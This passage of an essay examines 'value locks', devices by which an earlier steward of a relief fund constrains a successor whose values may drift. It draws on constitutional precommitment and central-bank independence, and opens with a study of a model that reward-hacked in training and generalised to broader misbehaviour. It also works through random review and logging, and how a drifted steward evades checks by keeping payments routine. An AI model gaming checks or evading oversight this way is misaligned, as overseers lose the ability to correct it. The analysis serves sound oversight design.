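They also found that when the instructions during training told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated on nearly every task, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The check and the conduct it rewarded were much the same in both cases, so how the model turned out depended largely on how the instructions had described that conduct. The researchers had deliberately taught the model about the tricks and chosen tasks that allowed them, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training. They also measured behaviour in a range of new situations, which is better evidence about values than a single test score but still has to be interpreted.

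In practice, a lock can become a training check. If developers retrain the steward each year on the payments that the bank's program approved, the program's rules help shape the next steward. Exploiting a loophole that deprived the hungry of one payment in the first year could then become part of the steward's character. Menon and colleagues' work on inherited drift found that a model can also pick up patterns from the record in its context without any change to its weights. A long list of refusals and approvals might therefore influence even a frozen steward.

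### Who aims the change

Locke's claim is wrong in its simple form, because constraints on action can change what people attend to, practise and believe, and any of these may change what they value. But the argument for the limits of value locks doesn't depend on his claim. Its first three premises are about what a device can check, and a device may well influence something it can't check.

Anyone trying to change an agent's values has to notice how the agent is responding and adjust the pressure to suit. Proast's magistrate was supposed to apply just enough force to make people think. A mechanical enforcer responds only to whether its predicate is satisfied. It lifts the constraint when the dissenter sits in church, the breath sample is clean or the payee is on the list, and it doesn't register whether the pressure has led the person to care or only made him resentful or cunning.

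People can still use a device as part of a plan to shape values, as Florida did. An early steward could require its successor to eat at one of the kitchens every month before the program released any money. This rule is sensible because regular meals with the people who depend on the fund might do more to sustain the successor's concern for them than any limit on payments. The program could check for a signed receipt from the kitchen, but a bored successor could collect one without eating. Somebody at the table would have to notice whether the successor was still interested in the people there.

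## When a lock that checks only proxies is worth accepting

If only a person can notice whether the successor still cares, the early steward might appoint one instead of using the program. The appointee could visit the kitchens, ask what each payment was for and approve a baker after a flood. But the fund would then depend on the appointee's values, which can also change.

### A device or a judge

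The early steward has to choose between a device that protects only proxies, because it can't interpret what a payment means, and a guardian that can interpret it. Such a guardian has to use judgement, so it may drift, make mistakes or give in to someone persuasive.

Governments face the same choice over inflation. They want it low in the long run but are tempted to raise it to create jobs. Elster (1994), in *Constitutional Courts and Central Banks*, considers two remedies. One is to write a mechanical rule into the law, but a simple rule leaves too little room to respond to unexpected events, and a rule that gave the best response to every event would be impossibly complex. The other is to leave the decision to an independent central bank. Elster warns that independent banks and courts "may run amok", because central bankers and constitutional lawyers sometimes belong to dogmatic schools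 of thought. A rigid bank can cause unemployment, and a dogmatic court can delay badly needed reforms.

Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, argues that giving a guardian more autonomy makes a commitment more credible, but also makes the guardian more likely to use its power against whoever appointed it. The young Russian's wife can hold out against her husband only if he can't replace her, but then he also can't replace her if she decides to keep the estates.

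*Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009) discusses Jeremy Waldron's objection that a constitutional court isn't like Ulysses's ropes, because judges exercise independent judgement and a community that appoints a court therefore submits to somebody else's opinion of what its commitments require. Elster accepts that courts develop interpretations with only a loose connection to the original text. He thinks countries have to choose between too little enforcement, when no court punishes clear violations, and too much, when a court strikes down laws compatible with the constitution.

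He suggests putting checks on the checks. When he wrote, Romania's parliament could override the country's constitutional court by a two-thirds majority in each chamber. But this kind of check returns power to the body the court was supposed to restrain, and any further guardian will again be either a device or a judge.

Extra guardians can still help. Suppose the steward and a judge each have a 20% chance of drifting. If they drift independently, the chance that both drift is only 4%. If they share friends and an income, like the Russian and his wife, that chance could be close to 20%. The early steward should therefore look for a judge who leads a different life from its own and has nothing to gain from the fund.

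### Devices that delay, record or refer

The early steward can also combine the two, by having a device do the mechanical work and leaving the rest to people.

The program might hold every payment for 30 days. Elster's chapter *Ulysses Revisited* (2000) lists delay among the ways people bind themselves. Delay can work against impulses without anybody's help. Elster, in *Ulises revisitado*, reports that heavy drinkers drink less where liquor shops close on Saturdays and people have to buy their drink a day ahead. But he sets aside lasting changes of preference, such as the young Russian's, because he sees nothing like them in constitutional precommitment. A drifted steward would submit its requests 30 days earlier. The delay helps against drift only if somebody examines the waiting payments and can cancel them, so the early steward has to trust that person.

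Another device might only keep records. Each entry in a tamper-evident log includes a hash of the entry before it, so altering an old entry would change every later hash, and anyone who had kept a recent hash could detect the alteration. The log doesn't show that the entries were true when written. It also achieves nothing unless its readers care about the hungry and have the power to act. Elster describes a political equivalent in Norway, where the government can give instructions to the central bank but must make them public.

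Third, the program could approve routine payments and refer the rest to a judge. The early steward then has to trust both the judge and the rule that defines "routine". A steward whose values have drifted would keep its requests routine, as it did when it sent 10,000 to its ally's charity every Monday.

The program can make this harder by referring payments at random. If it refers one in ten, the chance that it refers none of 52 weekly payments is 0.9^52, or about 0.4%. Even a judge who recognised a bad payment only half the time would have a 93% chance of catching at least one in the year (1 − 0.95^52), provided her mistakes were independent. They wouldn't be if the charity's false accounts deceived her in the same way every time. The judge can also be chosen at random. Elster notes that assigning judges to cases this way prevents a justice minister from picking a "reliable" one for a delicate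 case.

### What an imperfect lock is worth

A lock doesn't have to protect the early steward's values completely to be worth having. A simple rule is to accept it when

probability of drift × share of the loss prevented × loss > cost of the good acts blocked

Suppose the steward has a 20% chance of drifting at the start of the year. Without the program, a drifted steward could send its ally the whole 1,000,000. With the program, it can send 520,000 in a year, so the program prevents a loss of 480,000. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 480,000 = 96,000.

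Suppose the program refuses two good payments of 10,000 each in an ordinary year, and there is a 10% chance of a flood in which its refusals would do 150,000 in harm. If the steward hasn't drifted, the expected cost is 20,000 + 15,000 = 35,000. Multiplying that by the 80% chance of no drift gives 28,000, so the lock is worth accepting. At these costs, it is worth accepting whenever the chance of drift is above about 7%. The true threshold is probably lower, because money the program refuses to release stays in the fund and can buy meals later.

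The benefit changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Share of the loss prevented | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The original figures | 48% | 96,000 |
| The chance of drift is 5% | 48% | 24,000 |
| No charity may receive more than 10,000 in four weeks, but three others pass on most of their payments, so the ally still gets 442,000 | 55.8% | 111,600 |
| Somebody reviews the payments after 13 weeks and stops the bad ones | 87% | 174,000 |
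| Nobody reviews the payments for 100 weeks | 0% | 0 |

With a 5% chance of drift, blocking good payments would cost about 33,000, so the steward should do without this lock. The last two rows show that the program mostly provides extra time, which is valuable only if somebody uses it.

Installing a lock may make people less watchful. Suppose that before the program existed, a bank clerk telephoned a trustee about unusual transfers, and her calls would have stopped half of all attempts to empty the fund. Once the program is running, the clerk assumes it has checked everything and stops calling. If the steward drifts, the program saves 480,000 in the first year, but the clerk would have saved 500,000 on average. The expected benefit is now 0.2 × (480,000 − 500,000) = −4,000, even before counting the good payments the program blocks. The early steward should therefore ask who will stop paying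 attention because of the lock, and perhaps arrange for the clerk to keep calling.

The probability of drift is the hardest figure to estimate because the agent has to judge its own weaknesses. John argues in *When Commitment Fails* that commitment contracts can harm people who choose the wrong one, and presents evidence that people often do. They may adopt a contract they would be better off without because they are overconfident about their attention, their income or the shocks they will face. A steward could similarly overestimate how well its rules would hold against a successor that knew them thoroughly.

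An agent may also fail to guard against faults it already has. Elster observes that people writing a constitution have no incentive to protect it from prejudices they already hold. He thinks Bulgaria's 1991 constitution should have protected ethnic minorities strongly. But most of the assembly shared the widespread hostility to Turks, and the protection was weaker than in any other new Eastern European constitution. A steward that already slightly favoured its ally would probably put the ally's charity on the list without questioning the choice.

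### How much freedom to leave

The early steward also has to decide how tight to make the lock. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study this problem for someone who expects to be tempted to spend too much. Applied to the relief fund, the model has a fixed budget to divide between spending *c* this year and *k* next year. Only the successor will learn this year's level of need, θ. The early steward wants to maximise the expected value of

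θU(c) + W(k)

where U and W measure the benefit of spending in each year. The successor will instead maximise

θU(c) + βW(k)

where β is at most 1. A lower β means that the successor cares less about next year. The early steward chooses which divisions of the budget to leave open.

Suppose need can be low (θ = 0.8) or high (θ = 1.2). Amador and colleagues prove that if β is below 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67, the early steward should fix one budget whatever the need. If β is higher, the steward should let the successor choose between two budgets, although it may have to allow more spending this year than it considers ideal. If β is close enough to 1, these can be the steward's two ideal budgets, and the successor will choose the right one. How much freedom the successor should have therefore depends on how biased it is compared with how much need varies.

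If an outsider could verify the need, this trade-off would disappear, because a rule could set the budget according to θ. The bank's program can't do this because it has no access to θ.

When need can take any value in a range, the best lock always includes a cap on this year's spending. The successors that want to spend the most would spend more than the early steward would want at any level of need, so the cap can block that excess without blocking any spending the steward would want. Amador and colleagues also work out when the best lock is a simple cap with freedom below it.

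In the model, drift is mild: the early steward's successor still cares about need and acts on what it learns about need, but is too impatient. A successor that served only its ally would ignore need, so the early steward would gain nothing by leaving it more freedom. Because the early steward doesn't know which kind of successor it will have, it should probably choose a tighter limit than the one the model gives for impatience alone.

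### Aims that suit a lock

A spending cap suits a lock because the amount the device measures is what the early steward wants to limit. Other suitable aims include keeping records intact and mistakes reversible. Stewards with many different values need money left in the account, accurate records and a chance to correct their errors, whether they want to feed people, house them or teach them. The early steward can therefore protect these things without predicting exactly what its successor ought to do, and a device can usually detect a breach.

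| Aim | What the device checks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 200,000 in reserve | The balance | The reserve never helps anybody |
| Limit the cost of one mistake | The size of each payment | The steward makes many small mistakes |
| Keep payments reversible | That each payment waits 30 days | Nobody reviews it in that time |
| Keep the records intact | The chain of hashes | The entries were false from the start |
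| Care for the hungry | The number of meals reported | The meals are thin or imaginary |
| Treat kitchens fairly | That each gets the same amount | The kitchens have very different needs |
| Be honest about the purpose of payments | That each comes with a written reason | The reason isn't the real one |

The last three aims depend on facts or motives that the device can't assess, but it can still protect parts of those aims. If the steward has to choose between two equally good kitchens, a program can draw lots fairly, but somebody still has to decide that the kitchens are equally good.

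A lock can work well when its proxy is close to what matters, as in an example from a Denver clinic that Elster takes from Schelling. Patients trying to give up cocaine could write a letter confessing their addiction, leave it with the clinic and agree to random laboratory tests. If a test found cocaine, the clinic would post the letter. One doctor addressed his to the state board of medical examiners and asked it to revoke his licence. The arrangement suited these patients because a cocaine test closely measures what they wanted to stop. It couldn't have made the doctor a more considerate father, because no test measures consideration that closely.

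Sánchez-Cuenca draws a similar distinction in politics. He finds it easy to justify commitments that make democracy possible, but objects to those that protect particular outcomes, such as a balanced budget, from democratic decisions. The early steward likewise has a better case for a rule that preserves its successor's ability to choose well than for one requiring the fund to always buy soup.

But preconditions are useful for bad aims too. A steward that keeps the reserve intact for ten years also keeps it available for its ally. Protecting the reserve helps the hungry only if someone who cares about them will be able to use it.

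Even a close proxy gives little protection if the people it restrains can change the rule. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, a 1985 American law, was supposed to balance the federal budget by 1991 through automatic spending cuts. As Sánchez-Cuenca describes it, the law exempted some crucial programmes and applied the cuts only when the deficit missed its target by a wide margin. Congress changed the schedule in 1987, and there were accounting tricks. The deficit in 1991 was $265 billion.

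### When the later values are better

So far we have assumed that the early steward's values are the ones worth keeping. But its successor might come to see that hungry people in the next town matter just as much, and the lock would stop it from acting on this better view. By the early steward's standards, the new view might even count as drift.

Constitutions have protected serious moral mistakes in this way. Sánchez-Cuenca mentions that the American constitution shielded two clauses from amendment until 1808, including one that prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves.

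Elster came to doubt that self-binding is a good model for constitutions. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he recalls the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that people in politics only try to tie other people's hands, not their own. Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than the view that constitutions are essentially self-binding. He adds that even Ulysses put wax in the rowers' ears. In the French constitution of 1791, for example, the assembly forbade the king to bring troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its permission, and the king had no part in that decision. Elster also describes how 51% of an assembly, expecting to lose support, could entrench its view so that its opponents would later need a 67% majority.

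The same doubt applies to a value lock. The more the successor's values differ from the early steward's, the more the lock resembles one agent ruling another rather than self-control. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a constitutional framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people today. Waldron also objects that the self doing the binding isn't clearly in a better position to judge. Ulysses obviously judges worse while the Sirens are singing, but a steward that has run a relief fund for 20 years may understand hunger better than it did at the start.

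The early steward can reply that the money is for the hungry, who have a claim to it whichever steward is in charge. This justifies some restraint on the successor without assuming that earlier values are always better. For example, an agent that only wants to preserve its own taste in music can't appeal to anyone else's claim.

### Amending the lock

One solution is to let the successor amend the lock when it has good reason to. The device then needs a test for accepting amendments, and it can apply that test only to what it receives, such as requests, signatures and waiting times. A drifted successor can pass any test that a wiser one can, unless the test requires something that the drifted one can't or won't provide.

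Most amendment procedures filter out hasty or unpopular changes but don't test the aims behind them. In Norway, one parliament has to propose an amendment and a later one has to adopt it. Under one procedure in Bulgaria, an amendment needs the votes of three-quarters of all members on three different days. If it gets only two-thirds, its supporters can try again after two to five months, and two-thirds is then enough. A patient and popular leader with bad aims can satisfy these rules.

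Landau and Dixon warn in *Constraining Constitutional Change* that leaders can use amendments to extend term limits or undermine courts. *‘Abusive Constitutionalism’ in a Complex Political Universe* (Dixon and Landau, 2021) lists ten African countries, including Uganda, Rwanda and Cameroon, where elected presidents stayed in office beyond the date the constitution originally set. Other amendments have abolished slavery and given women the vote. A machine that checked only whether each amendment had followed the procedure would accept both kinds.

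A country can try to rule out some amendments, as Article 79 of Germany's Basic Law does for certain fundamental provisions. But Sánchez-Cuenca points out that Article 79 can itself be amended, so a determined majority could repeal the protection first and then change what it protected. Germany's constitutional court can also strike down amendments that conflict with basic constitutional principles, which returns the decision to judges.

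Another approach is to allow changes in only one direction. According to Elster, the Romanian and Hungarian constitutions allowed people to extend certain rights but never to restrict them. The early steward could allow its successor to lower the limit on payments but not to raise it. This works for a number, although a successor that lowered the limit too far couldn't raise it again. It works less well for a list of payees, because adding a name could either save a flooded town or enrich the ally.

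The content of an amendment can also provide evidence. Kim Lane Scheppele's *Autocratic Legalism* advises suspicion when an elected leader mounts a sustained attack on the institutions meant to hold him to account. A trustee might likewise examine a request to abolish random reviews more closely than a request to add a baker. But a wiser steward may also need to remove a bad check, so the request alone isn't conclusive.

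A request to amend the lock may itself be a warning sign. Suppose the values of 20% of successors have drifted, and that 90% of those successors ask to loosen the lock, as do 10% of the rest. Then 18% of all successors are drifted ones who ask and 8% are sound ones who ask, so 69% of requests come from drifted successors. Refusing every request would block the good ones too. A trustee who could investigate each case would do better, provided her own values had not drifted.

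The early steward could also schedule a review in advance, so that its successor can't choose a convenient moment. Elster mentions that Pennsylvania's 1776 constitution provided for an elected council to review it every seven years. Or the lock could expire on a fixed date, which would limit the harm from the early steward's mistakes, but a drifted successor might wait until then.

A lock that nobody can amend may also encourage people to go around it. Elster quotes Alexis de Tocqueville, who helped draft the French constitution of 1848 and thought it less dangerous to make orderly change easy than to try to make a form of government permanent. A steward that can't get a flooded town's baker added to the list might persuade donors to give to a new fund instead. If that fund had no lock, a steward whose values later drifted could empty it.
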